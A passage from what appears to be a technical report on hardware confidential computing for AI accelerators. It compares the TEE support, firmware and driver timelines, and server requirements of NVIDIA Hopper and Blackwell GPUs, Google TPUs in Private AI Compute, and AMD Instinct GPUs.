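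A software release could bring the slow method back to Hopper, but it could not add the circuits that make encryption fast. Eight-GPU Hopper servers are therefore only partly protected. The provider's hypervisor has little opportunity to interfere with the links, because the customer's virtual machine controls the GPUs at both ends and the switches between them. But somebody who tapped the NVLink wiring inside the server would see parts of the computation unencrypted.

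NVIDIA's list of posts dates the general availability of Protected PCIe to 23 April 2025, 28 to 30 months after the H100 went on sale and 14 months after the single-GPU mode became generally available. Protected PCIe required firmware 1.7.0 or later and a driver from the r570 series or later. Some customers may have tried it sooner. The June 2024 release notes from NVIDIA (2024) already had a heading for Protected PCIe's limitations, although they named the same driver as the February notes. Nertney added multi-GPU instructions to the deployment guide in February 2025.

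The early firmware was also unreliable. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware and driver, advises against firmware 1.6.0 because a GPU might drop off the PCIe bus while the server is starting.

Even after general availability, Protected PCIe remained more limited than the single-GPU mode. It had no key rotation or profiling tools. Separate processes could not share GPU memory through CUDA's usual mechanism, and NVIDIA supported only its own communication library, NCCL. Most of these restrictions are in software, so later releases could lift them.

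### What NVIDIA expects software to fix

In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA describes some features as incompatible with confidential computing and says that others "might be enabled in a future release".

The features that might return include functions for timing events on the GPU, a service that lets several programs share one GPU, and the ability to use a newer CUDA toolkit with an older driver. None of these requires access to the GPU from outside the protected environment, but NVIDIA's engineers would have to write and test the software.

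Most of the incompatible features require the TEE to interact with outside devices or software. GPUDirect RDMA, for example, lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the processor, and operators use it to connect many servers for one large training job. But the network card belongs to the provider, and the GPU's firewall is designed to keep such devices out of protected memory. NVIDIA also rules out functions that let a program import memory from other software, because a TEE may not interact with outside resources in this way. A release that allowed either would weaken the protection unless the outside device could prove its identity and encrypt its traffic, which requires hardware in that device as well.

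This sorting is NVIDIA's own judgement, and the company could revise it. It had already moved several limitations from one release to the next, including the February 2024 limit of one GPU per virtual machine. In August 2025, NVIDIA called the same limit on Blackwell temporary.

### Blackwell, one GPU and then eight

The starting date for Blackwell is approximate. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports an NVIDIA revenue forecast that covers Blackwell sales from the start of 2025. The B200, the Blackwell GPU used in eight-GPU servers, may have reached its first customers somewhat before or after that.

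In August 2025 NVIDIA made single-GPU confidential mode generally available on the B200, with driver 580.65.06 and CUDA 13.0. The board also needed VBIOS 97.00.C5.00.xx, which came with version 1.2.0 of the HGX Blackwell firmware. NVIDIA reissued the release notes within the month to update that version number. B200 owners with an older VBIOS therefore had to install new signed firmware to run the mode in a supported configuration.

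Firmware may therefore have enabled the TEE on finished boards. The same notes also set a minimum VBIOS for the H100. However, NVIDIA does not explain whether the older VBIOS lacked the feature or ran it with faults. It marks only another GPU as new in these notes, which suggests that the B200 already had some form of preview support.

The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, which Mandakolathur updated for Blackwell in the same month, shows why release notes are better evidence than product descriptions. It describes a Blackwell multi-GPU mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink as one NVIDIA "currently supports", but according to the release notes, customers could assign only one GPU to each confidential virtual machine.

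In the forum thread on NVLink encryption, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight B200s. Someone replied that the feature would come in an upcoming release. The user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

The posts are undated, but the deployment guide can be used to estimate when the B200's multi-GPU mode became available. Nertney first updated the guide for Blackwell on 7 January 2026. The April edition lists the mode and, according to the version history, differs from January's only in terminology. The mode was therefore very probably available by January 2026, about a year after Blackwell sales began and five months after the single-GPU mode. On Hopper, the move from single-GPU to multi-GPU mode took 14 months and did not deliver encrypted links.

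The guide also says that on Hopper, the provider assigns the switches to the customer's virtual machine. For Blackwell, Nertney's instructions instead install Fabric Manager, the software that runs the switches, on the provider's host. This is probably because the GPUs encrypt what they send over NVLink, so the provider can manage the switches without being able to read the traffic.

Support for the B300, which is based on a revised design called Blackwell Ultra, came later still. CRN Asia described Blackwell Ultra products as fast-selling in January 2026, but the April edition of the deployment guide did not list the B300. By July, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* listed the B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption, and NVIDIA had tested it with driver 595.71.05 and firmware from the 1.4 series. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Confidential Containers,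 a way of running each group of containers in its own protected virtual machine, show the same order. Version 1.0.0 covers the B200, and the draft notes for version 1.1.0 add the B300.

Software can enable one of a chip's hardware features while leaving another unusable. Blackwell has hardware for TEE-I/O, which removes the need for a bounce buffer. In the August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TEE-I/O in one passage as an option that customers can use with a compatible processor and "supported firmware and driver releases", and in another as a future feature. Every Blackwell mode listed in NVIDIA's release notes that month used a bounce buffer.

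### Whether Blackwell encrypts its on-package memory

Weights and data on the H100 are stored in plaintext in the high-bandwidth memory inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA's documents indicate that the B200 works the same way.

The best evidence is a difference between two entries in the August 2025 release notes. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts transactions with its external video memory. The B200's entry has almost the same wording but does not include this statement. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wiring much more easily.

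The white paper fits this reading. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among NVIDIA's goals, but they do not claim that the GPUs encrypt high-bandwidth memory. This is partly an argument from silence, but NVIDIA mentions memory encryption for a lesser product and would have every reason to mention it for the B200, so the omission is fairly strong evidence.

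When one B200 sends part of a model to another, the data travels over NVLink as ciphertext, and the receiving GPU decrypts it before using it. Anyone who could read the memory inside either GPU package would still get the plaintext.

### Confidential Bare Metal and the Grace Blackwell racks

NVIDIA also sells Blackwell in racks, such as the Grace Blackwell NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs to 36 of NVIDIA's Arm-based Grace CPUs. The GPUs are from the same generation as the B200, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for Confidential Containers includes no Grace Blackwell racks, and the only CPUs it lists are from Intel and AMD.

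The Grace CPU probably lacked the hardware support needed for a rack-scale TEE. In CRN Asia's report, NVIDIA's Dion Harris credits the confidential-computing feature of Vera, Grace's successor, with making the first rack-scale TEE possible. If Grace had been able to run confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA could presumably have made that claim a generation earlier.

On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, another way to protect these racks. With bare metal, the customer rents a whole server and runs an operating system directly on it, without the provider's hypervisor. Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors. The article also reports that Google Cloud was extending its support to A4X Max instances, which run on the GB300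 version of the rack.

This arrangement changes whom the customer has to trust. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor protects the customer's memory even if somebody takes over the host's operating system. NVIDIA states in its documentation that without a confidential virtual machine, the infrastructure owner remains outside the runtime trust boundary, but "the tenant's host software and administrators remain trusted".

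So the customer takes over work that the hardware would otherwise make less critical:

- It has to secure the host's operating system and drivers, because an intruder with full control of them could read the weights from the memory of the program that loads them.
- It has to limit and monitor its own administrators, who have the access that a hypervisor's administrators would otherwise have.
- It has to verify the environment itself, because the machine may arrive with software or settings that the provider chose.

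NVIDIA aims the mode at AI laboratories and model owners that want to run models on dedicated machines. Such a company has the staff to run its own servers and mainly worries that the data centre's owner will copy its weights. The company in the medical-records example, which rents a single GPU, would gain little from the mode because it would have to rent a much larger machine and administer it itself.

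It is unclear whether customers can use the mode yet. On its product page, NVIDIA presents it as one of three ways to deploy confidential computing, but gives no release date, driver or firmware version. Jiemian reports on partners' plans, including a plan by the AI company Cohere to build the mode into its Model Vault service.

If NVIDIA delivers it on racks already in data centres, it will substantially extend protection without new accelerators. GB300 racks existed well before the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* describes Dell's first deliveries, to the cloud company CoreWeave, and CRN Asia's account implies that such products were selling widely by January 2026, so at least nine months passed between those sales and the announcement. The protection would still be partial under the definition used here, because a full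 TEE protects the workload from the host's system software as well as from the machine's owner.

### Vera Rubin

In January 2026, NVIDIA presented the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA designed the rack's protection to cover the whole rack, so a model spread over all 72 GPUs would stay inside one protected domain, while the B200's encrypted mode covers at most eight GPUs.

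This requires the Vera processor to isolate the customer's virtual machine, the GPUs to protect their own memory and registers, and the links between all these chips to carry data that outsiders cannot read. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus across the processors, the GPUs and NVLink. NVIDIA says, less specifically, that the rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". Hopper protects its memory with firewalls alone, so NVIDIA's description leaves open whether Rubin encrypts its on-package memory.

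In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the Rubin platform's seven chips were in full production, and CRN Asia reported that partners would sell the products from the second half of the year. NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, but it does not name a driver or firmware release that enables the rack-wide mode.

NVIDIA could release that software together with the racks, but its record suggests some caution. H100 customers waited more than a year for a generally available single-GPU mode, and B200 customers waited about a year for encrypted NVLink across a server. Two generations are a small sample, and the Blackwell delays were shorter. If there is a delay, owners of the first racks will have dormant hardware, and only NVIDIA can supply the software to enable it.

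### Exclusions and one-way updates

Confidential computing support for a generation of chips does not extend to every product in it. The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer built around GB10, a chip that combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. According to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the machine does not support confidential computing, and the exclusion is specific to GB10.

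The reply does not explain why. GB10 may lack some of the circuits, or NVIDIA may have disabled them or decided not to write the software. An owner cannot tell which, so for practical purposes the TEE is absent. Its absence matters less than it would in a data centre, because the owner of a desktop computer usually operates it too.

Other exclusions depend on the server rather than the GPU. NVIDIA limited Protected PCIe to air-cooled HGX servers with eight Hopper GPUs and four switches. Cooling does not change what the GPU's circuits can do, so the restriction probably reflects which servers NVIDIA had tested. However, NVIDIA's August 2025 notes give firmware versions for the H800 and H20 in single-GPU mode. NVIDIA made these two Hopper GPUs for China under US export restrictions, and it evidently kept the TEE in them.

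Operators who install an update may also be unable to reverse it. In its compatibility matrix, NVIDIA states that it does not support downgrading to HGX Hopper firmware 1.7.1 or earlier for operators who use confidential computing with version 1.8.0 or later. NVIDIA does not say there whether the GPU would refuse the older firmware. Version 1.8.0 was the minimum for the H100 and H200 in the August 2025 release notes, so the restriction applies to operators who followed those notes.

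A ban on returning to older firmware protects customers, because old firmware keeps its valid signature even after researchers find a flaw in it. A dishonest provider could reinstall it and attack a customer through the known flaw. Nertney and Mandakolathur count software rollback among the attacks that NVIDIA's confidential mode must withstand. Attestation would reveal the old version, but this protects only customers who check the version and reject it.

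The ban can also hurt honest operators. If a new version has a fault like the one in firmware 1.6.0, which could make GPUs drop off the bus, they cannot return to the last version that worked and have to wait for NVIDIA to sign a corrected one.

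## What deployment guides require of the rest of the server

A GPU in confidential mode also needs a confidential virtual machine, which depends on the server's processor, motherboard firmware and the operator's system software. Most of these come from companies other than NVIDIA, and an update cannot supply all of them.

### The checklist

Server makers and NVIDIA publish guides to what each layer needs. Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* is one of the most detailed. It is based on two servers with Hopper GPUs, one with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and the other with fifth-generation AMD EPYC processors. The table combines Hailu's list with the minimum versions NVIDIA published in August 2025, the newer versions in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, and a memory rule from Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article about TDX.

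| Item | What the guides require | Can software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | A Hopper or Blackwell model that NVIDIA supports | No |
| Processor | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP, or Intel Xeon with TDX | No |
| Memory modules | 8 or 16 per processor on Dell's Intel servers | No, but a technician can add them |
| Motherboard firmware | Settings for SEV-SNP or TDX, all switched on | Yes, if the server maker provides them |
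| Processor's security firmware | SEV firmware 1.51 or later on AMD, a suitable TDX module on Intel | Yes, with files from AMD or Intel |
| GPU firmware | HGX Hopper 1.8.0 or later for the H100 | Yes, with files from NVIDIA |
| Host kernel | Linux 6.11 or later, with 6.17 recommended in 2026 | Yes |
| Hypervisor | KVM with QEMU 9.2.1, plus firmware for the virtual machine | Yes |
| Guest system | Ubuntu 24.04 | Yes |
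| NVIDIA driver | 580 series, installed in the guest | Yes |
| GPU verifier | Version 2.5.0 or later for Hopper | Yes |

The GPU and the processor are the only components that neither an update nor an inexpensive part can make suitable. The motherboard firmware is less certain, because the operator depends on the server maker to expose the right settings. Hailu changes nine of these settings on the Intel server. Several turn on memory encryption, and one divides the encryption keys between TDX and ordinary memory encryption. Dell requires a non-zero value for that setting, since TDX would otherwise have no keys. SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, also has to be on because TDX uses it for remote attestation. Intel plans to retire SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so it will eventually have to change how TDX handles attestation.

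The processor's own TEE also has a software part. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) shows an AMD server with old security firmware, where the kernel reports that SEV-SNP needs version 1.51 and does not start it. The operator can fix this by downloading a file from AMD, copying it into a system folder and rebooting. On Intel servers, the equivalent is the TDX module, and an outdated one can stop TDX from starting.

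The kernel once took the most work to set up. Nertney's instructions have the operator download AMD's development branch of Linux 5.19, edit a script to enable some cryptographic functions, build the kernel, apply two patches for the H100 and build it again. By 2026 most of this work was no longer necessary. NVIDIA reports that Ubuntu 25.04 supports SEV-SNP on the host without modification and that Ubuntu 25.10 does the same for TDX. Operators whose hosts run Ubuntu 24.04 still need special builds or have to move to a newer system.

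The host needs no NVIDIA driver, because Linux passes the GPU to the virtual machine through a generic mechanism. The operator only has to set the GPU's mode. An H100 cannot be in confidential mode and Protected PCIe mode at the same time, so Hailu's scripts turn one off before turning on the other.

### Two servers with the same H100

Suppose the provider in the medical-records example owns two servers of the same model, the Dell XE9680, each with eight H100s. One has fifth-generation Xeon processors (Emerald Rapids), and the other has fourth-generation ones (Sapphire Rapids). Dell supports TDX on the first but not the second.

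On the first server, the provider checks the memory modules, turns on the TDX settings and reboots. The kernel log should then show that the TDX module has initialised. The provider updates the GPU firmware, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts a confidential virtual machine with one H100 attached. The customer installs the driver, after which NVIDIA's command-line tool shows that confidential computing is on and only attestation remains.

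The second server does as well on the GPU items. Its H100s can run the same firmware, and the provider can probably switch them to confidential mode, since that setting is stored on the GPU board. But the TDX option in the motherboard's setup menu is missing or cannot be selected. A newer kernel or driver would not help, because the processor cannot create the confidential virtual machine that the customer's driver is supposed to run in.

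The provider could still attach the GPU to an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can read, and the GPU's own report might not reveal this. NVIDIA says its attestation service checks that report together with measurements from the processor's TEE.

Moving the virtual machine to another machine does not help either. In the forum thread *Can I test Confidential Computing with H100 and TDX on Different Machines*, the owner of several eight-GPU H100 servers whose processors do not support TDX asks whether they could work with a workstation that does. The person who answers cannot think of a way and suggests getting a TDX processor for the GPUs. The owner could then give one GPU to a confidential virtual machine and leave the other seven in production.

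That last suggestion may work for a test, but NVIDIA does not support it in Confidential Containers, where the operator must configure every GPU in the server for confidential computing. The operator would have to take all eight GPUs out of ordinary service.

Replacing the processors might be feasible in a Dell server, since Dell lists the same server models for both processor generations, although its article does not describe such an upgrade. It would cost far less than replacing eight H100s, but it is still a hardware change that requires new parts and downtime for every server.

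### Which processors the H100 servers had

The fourth-generation Xeon matters because so many H100 servers were designed around it. NVIDIA's *The Greenest Generation*, published for that processor's launch, describes its use in the DGX H100 and in partners' H100 servers. NVIDIA specifies two 56-core Intel Xeon 8480C processors for the DGX H100, its own eight-GPU system.

Intel planned general availability of TDX for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. It made some custom fourth-generation chips with TDX for selected cloud providers but did not sell them generally.

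The remaining fourth-generation chips seem to contain at least some of the TDX circuits. A student posting as littleQ on Intel's forum could not find the TDX options on a Dell R760 with a Xeon 4410Y. An Intel support technician replied that TDX is present in the larger Sapphire Rapids designs "for technology readiness and enabling", but that only specific models support it. The processor in many H100 servers is therefore something like a dormant chip, with Intel rather than NVIDIA deciding what is enabled. It is unclear from the replies whether Intel disabled TDX with fuses, which no update could reverse.

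The 8480C is unlikely to be an exception, although Intel did produce custom parts with TDX. When NVIDIA announced general availability on the H100, the only Intel processors it listed were Emerald Rapids, and it would hardly have left out the processor in its own flagship server if it worked. DGX H100 owners therefore very probably have eight GPUs with TEEs that can be switched on, but no supported way to use those TEEs without new processors.

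The *Reference Implementations* table on a later NVIDIA page lists Sapphire Rapids beside Emerald Rapids under Intel TDX, but NVIDIA's requirements for Protected PCIe and its list for Confidential Containers both omit Sapphire Rapids. The table most likely refers to the cloud providers' special chips. Ubuntu's *Confidential Computing with Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* makes this distinction explicit by including only "select SKUs" of the fourth generation. An operator with an ordinary Sapphire Rapids server should not rely on NVIDIA's table as confirmation of TDX support.

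AMD servers are in a better position. NVIDIA's announcement lists the third and fourth generations of EPYC, Milan and Genoa, without limiting support to special models. Milan was on sale before the H100, so operators who paired H100s with EPYC processors could generally reach a supported configuration through updates and settings alone. A provider who bought the same GPU in the same month but chose Intel processors might not have been able to do the same.

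NVIDIA's later systems do not have this problem. The DGX B200 has fifth-generation Xeon 8570 processors, and the DGX B300 has Xeon 6.

### What the lists leave out

A guide is good evidence that a combination works, because somebody usually built and tested it, but it is weaker evidence that other combinations fail. Hailu's AMD server has a fifth-generation EPYC, while NVIDIA's processor lists stop at Genoa. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* labels the EPYC 9555 as Genoa, though that model belongs to the next generation. NVIDIA's lists seem to lag behind what it has tested.

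Customers may not get confidential GPU computing even when a server has all the listed parts. OpenMetal, a hosting company, rents servers with H200 GPUs and Xeon 6530P processors that support TDX, and NVIDIA supports the H200 with that processor family. Yet OpenMetal offers confidential virtual machines and virtual machines with a GPU attached, but doesn't combine the two. Its GPU customers rent a whole physical server instead, which keeps other tenants out, but they must still trust OpenMetal.

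None of these guides gives the number of servers that meet the requirements. Estimating it would require sales figures for H100 servers by processor model and some idea of how many operators have installed the necessary firmware. The launch material suggests that a substantial share of the early Intel machines cannot meet the requirements as sold, but a percentage cannot be calculated from it. It also contains little about the large cloud companies, which design many of their own servers and are the most likely owners of the special Sapphire Rapids chips.

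### How TEE-I/O works

Every configuration in the checklist uses a bounce buffer, which requires no special PCIe hardware and so works even with Milan CPUs. TEE-I/O removes the buffer but requires more hardware support in both the CPU and the accelerator.

The PCIe standard calls the full procedure TDISP, short for TEE Device Interface Security Protocol. Linux developers have described the stages while adding support for it, among them Williams (2025), in *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, and Kardashevskiy (2026), in *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*. For a GPU, the sequence is:

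1. A trusted component on the processor's side, the TEE security manager, opens an authenticated session with the GPU and checks the GPU's certificate. The host relays the messages.
2. The security manager installs encryption keys at both ends of the PCIe link, in the processor's port and in the GPU. Circuits at each end then encrypt the traffic and detect tampering.
3. The hypervisor assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine. The GPU locks its configuration, so the host cannot alter it after the virtual machine has inspected it.
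4. The virtual machine requests a report on the GPU's interface, along with the GPU's certificates and measurements. If it is satisfied, it accepts the GPU, which moves from the locked state to the running state.
5. The processor now allows the GPU to read and write the virtual machine's private memory. With this direct memory access, the data no longer passes through shared pages.

The customer's software performs the fourth step, deciding whether to trust the device. According to a commit note in the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* code, the virtual machine must take additional steps before it can bring an assigned device inside its trusted boundary.

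Williams gives two reasons why a driver update to the host's operating system cannot replace the security manager in installing the link keys. First, the virtual machine does not trust the host, so it could not rely on keys the host had chosen. Second, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to set the keys in the processor's port. The security manager is firmware on a separate coprocessor on AMD, and software that runs in a protected mode of the main processor on Intel.

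TEE-I/O needs encryption circuits in the processor's PCIe port, a security manager, and memory controls that can admit an approved device. The GPU needs matching circuits on its side of the link, an identity it can prove, and a way to lock its configuration. The motherboard firmware may also matter, since Intel's Linux patches read a table from it when they set up the encryption. Software cannot add these circuits to a processor or GPU that lacks them.

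### How far TEE-I/O has reached real servers

Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6*, AnandP (2025), an Intel employee, wrote that many Xeon 6 chips already had the hardware, but that the host software and devices would probably not be ready until later in 2025. AnandP also wrote that NVIDIA planned support on Blackwell.

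The software took longer. In December 2025 Williams submitted the shared Linux code for TEE-I/O, along with AMD's code for link encryption. Two other vendors had also written implementations, but these were not included. The submission had been merged by the next day (pr-tracker-bot, 2025). The release, Linux 6.19, covered the first two steps above. The developers had planned this limit, describing the goal on LWN as link encryption "without confidential device-assignment". Link encryption authenticates the device and may protect against someone tapping the PCIe bus, but the GPU still cannot access a confidential virtual machine's private memory.

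AMD's next stage, in which the device locks its configuration and the virtual machine accepts it, was still a set of proposed patches in February 2026. In Kardashevskiy's plan, direct memory access comes after that and device attestation comes last.

Intel's code was further behind. In March, *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services* (Xu, 2026) proposed 31 patches for link encryption only, aimed at Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". The maintainers accepted one of the basic pieces, from *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026), into their development branch only in June, so the rest had probably missed 7.1.

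Some large cloud companies run their own hypervisors, so they do not have to wait for Linux. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* reported an "industry-first demonstration" of TDISP. The demonstration used Azure Boost, Microsoft's own networking and storage hardware, rather than a GPU. Microsoft is one of the companies closest to Intel on this, so a demonstration that late in the year suggests that customers could not yet rent TEE-I/O as an ordinary service.

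There is similar evidence from NVIDIA's newest systems. Intel (2026) announced in March that Xeon 6 would be the processor in the DGX Rubin NVL8, and advertised confidential computing between processor and GPU "with Encrypted Bounce Buffer". The announcement did not mention TDX Connect, although the processor family has it.

Whether today's Blackwell owners can ever switch to TEE-I/O depends on which server they bought. The DGX B300 has the Xeon 6776P, from the generation for which Intel announced TDX Connect, so firmware, kernel and driver updates might be enough. Intel made no such announcement for the fifth-generation Xeon in the DGX B200. That server's GPUs have the hardware for TEE-I/O, but its processors very probably do not, so it will likely always use the bounce buffer in confidential mode.

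## What other accelerator makers say about their chips

NVIDIA and AMD sell GPUs to operators they do not control, so the operators' customers need a way to check the GPU without trusting the operator. Google and Apple design accelerators largely for their own data centres and have used them to build services in which the main threat is their own staff. The companies therefore differ in how much they publish about their hardware and in who can check it.

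### Google's TPUs

In November 2025 Google launched Private AI Compute, which lets features on its phones send private data, such as the contents of the screen, to Gemini models too large to run on the phone. Google promises that nobody except the user, not even Google, can access the data. The models run on TPUs, so the promise depends on protecting data inside a TPU server.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that uses two kinds of protected server. Requests first pass through confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The model runs on a "hardened TPU platform", which Google says has security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Google calls the TPU hardware behind this platform the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. It extended its Titanium security architecture to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, Trillium, announced in May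 2024.

Google mostly describes the platform by what it achieves:

- The service's programs run only on machines whose software has passed attestation.
- Nobody can open a command shell on these machines, even in an emergency.
- A Titan chip, Google's own security chip, anchors the attestation with keys that Google installed at the factory. The attestation covers everything from the first piece of changeable code up to the operating system.
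- The machines keep a user's data only for as long as they need it to answer the request.

Google's account is much less detailed than NVIDIA's for the H100. Google does not explain how a TPU stops the host from reading its memory, or whether data sent between the host processor and the TPU is encrypted. It mentions memory encryption and a unit that limits which memory each device can access, but only for the service as a whole. Servers encrypt their connections to one another with ALTS, Google's internal counterpart to the encryption that secures websites, but Google does not mention encryption on the direct links between TPUs.

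Google most likely protects the data by locking down the whole TPU server. It allows the host to run only software that Google has approved, and administrators have no way to log in. This works well against a curious employee. But an attacker who found a flaw in the approved host software might reach data that a confidential virtual machine would still protect, because such a machine is built to withstand a hostile host.

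### How a request reaches the TPU

Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, describe the path of a request:

1. The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides its network address from Google.
2. The phone opens an encrypted session with a frontend server. The phone's software already contains the public half of a key pair, and an internal Google service called Keystore holds the private half.
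3. The frontend server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine, sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that manages the jobs in Google's data centres. Borg Prime checks the report and issues a token.
4. Keystore uses the private key on the server's behalf only if the server presents a valid token. Without it, the server cannot read the request.
5. The frontend passes the request to another protected server, which chooses a TPU server. These servers also need credentials from Borg Prime before they can connect to each other.
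6. The TPU server runs the model. Its answer returns through a server that checks it against Google's content policies.

The phone relies on a key and never examines evidence from the TPU server. Keystore relies on a token from Borg Prime, which checks the servers. Google calls this transitive trust.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data could leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allowed it. Google manages each under separate procedures, so one dishonest administrator should not be able to compromise the system. Google as a company could still access the data, despite its promise that it cannot, for example by having Borg Prime issue tokens to an altered frontend server that sent a copy of every request elsewhere.

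The consultants consider this unavoidable. A chip has to compute on plaintext, so its designer could always add a hidden way to leak the data. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, or for splitting a computation among providers so that none of them sees the whole input. But Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than these methods can handle.

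### What the audit covered

Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review in 2025. This is how Anderson and colleagues divided the time:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture, including the hardened TPU platform | 21 |
| Cryptography of the phone's session and of the connections to the model servers | 20 |
| Frontend server, relay, public log of software, crash handling and outgoing traffic | 44 |
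| Public summary | 15 |

The TPU platform was one of six components in the architecture review, so it received only part of those 21 days. The consultants reviewed its design and reported no attempt to read a TPU's memory or forge its attestation. They also left the AMD SEV-SNP platform out of scope.

The consultants' closest look at the TPU servers concerned crashes. A program that crashes often saves a copy of its memory for debugging, which here could include a user's messages. Google disabled these copies and crashed three programs over a shared screen to demonstrate this, including the one that serves the model. None of them saved its memory. But the consultants could see the programs' error output, and they had to rely on Google's assurance that it never contains private data. They also found two settings in the model-serving program that turned on remote crash reports, which Google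 said collect only metadata.

None of the main findings concerns the TPU. The most notable was that an attacker might be able to identify users of the relay from the timing of their traffic, though the consultants rated this hard to exploit. They also pointed out that the service does not pad messages before encrypting them, so an eavesdropper can infer the length of a request and its answer. Their recommendations included testing the running system to confirm that its controls work as designed.

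The audit is good evidence that Google's design makes sense and that Google has taken insider threats seriously, but it is weak evidence about the chip.

### Whether TPUs support confidential computing

The claim that TPUs do not support confidential computing can still be true for customers who rent them. If the company in the medical-records example rented a Trillium TPU to run its model, it would need a report from the chip that it could check itself before releasing the key to its weights. Google describes the attestation in Private AI Compute as "internal-facing", meaning that Google's systems compare each server with internal reference values and keep the result inside Google. The company would get no evidence that it could check.

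A TEE should also keep out the owner of the hardware, but Google makes, owns and operates its TPUs and is also the verifier. In its account of Private AI Compute, Google describes protection for its own service and does not offer it to customers who rent TPUs.

Google has taken a first step towards outside checks. Before a program handles traffic, Google publishes the program's cryptographic fingerprint in a public ledger, so the company cannot later deny running that version. Google also plans to let experts inspect attestation evidence and confirm that the evidence lists only approved programs.

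That plan would not need new chips. Trillium servers already have factory-installed keys, so Google could publish the certificates and reference values that an outside verifier needs. Trillium is therefore closest to the dormant case for outside customers, since Google already uses the protection and only Google can open it to others. Trillium might turn out to be partial, because a renter would also need protection from the host, and Google has not shown that a TPU can provide that.

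Google does not discuss TPUs before Trillium, the sixth generation. It says that the security architecture expanded to "TPU hardware" with that generation, which suggests that older TPUs lack some of the parts needed for full protection. They may still be able to get partial protection, because some of Google's measures, such as approved software and the ban on shell access, belong to the server.

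### AMD's Instinct GPUs up to the MI350 series

AMD's Instinct GPUs are the main alternative to NVIDIA's for operators who buy their accelerators. In its May 2025 datasheet for the MI355X, AMD lists several security features:

- Secure boot and secure update, so that the GPU runs only trusted firmware.
- An identity based on DICE, an industry scheme in which a device derives its keys from a built-in secret and a fingerprint of its first code.
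- SR-IOV, a standard way to make one device look like several, so that several virtual machines can share it.
- Security on Infinity Fabric, AMD's link between GPUs.

These features do not make a TEE, and AMD does not call them one. Secure boot and the DICE identity prove that the GPU is genuine and runs AMD's firmware. SR-IOV isolates tenants from one another, but the host still sets up and manages the shares, so SR-IOV does not protect a tenant from the provider. In its white paper on the architecture, AMD explains how operators can divide the GPU into as many as eight partitions, which again isolates workloads from one another.

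Of the four pieces of hardware that a TEE needs, the MI350 series has a protected device key and probably some link encryption. AMD has not described a way to block the host from the GPU's registers and memory, or an encryption engine for traffic between the processor and the GPU. On this evidence, the series has only part of the required hardware, although it could contain circuits that AMD has not documented.

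A year later, AMD made a stronger claim about the MI350P, an MI350-generation relative of the MI355X on a PCIe card that fits ordinary servers. AMD (2026) writes in a brochure that the card, combined with EPYC 9005 processors, secures applications and data "inside encrypted, trusted execution environments". But in the technical part of the brochure, AMD attributes this to AMD SEV, a processor feature. The GPU's own features are the same as in the 2025 datasheet: secure boot, secure update, DICE, sharing between tenants and encrypted communication.

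The brochure could mean that AMD has enabled circuits in the MI350 generation that it did not advertise in 2025. More probably, it means that the TEE is the confidential virtual machine on the processor, with the GPU attached from outside. The medical records would then be protected only until they reached the GPU. AMD also warns in the brochure that some of its technologies may need "third-party enablement or activation".

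AMD's version of TEE-I/O cannot make up for a GPU that lacks the hardware. AMD explains that the underlying TDISP standard requires the device to isolate the customer's data and workloads from the host's software. AMD does not list TDISP among the features of the MI355X or the MI350P.

The MI300X came one generation before the MI350 series. According to AMD, an MI350 server has the same system architecture as its predecessor, and the air-cooled MI350X was designed to fit existing server designs for the MI325X, an updated MI300X. AMD gives no indication that the MI350 series dropped a TEE that the older chips had. The MI300X therefore probably has partial TEE support at best, though this is an inference from its successor.

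### AMD's MI455X

AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026. It is the first Instinct GPU for which the company clearly describes a TEE. In its white paper on the new architecture, AMD lists the following:

- a root of trust on the chip, with support for SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs also use to prove their identity
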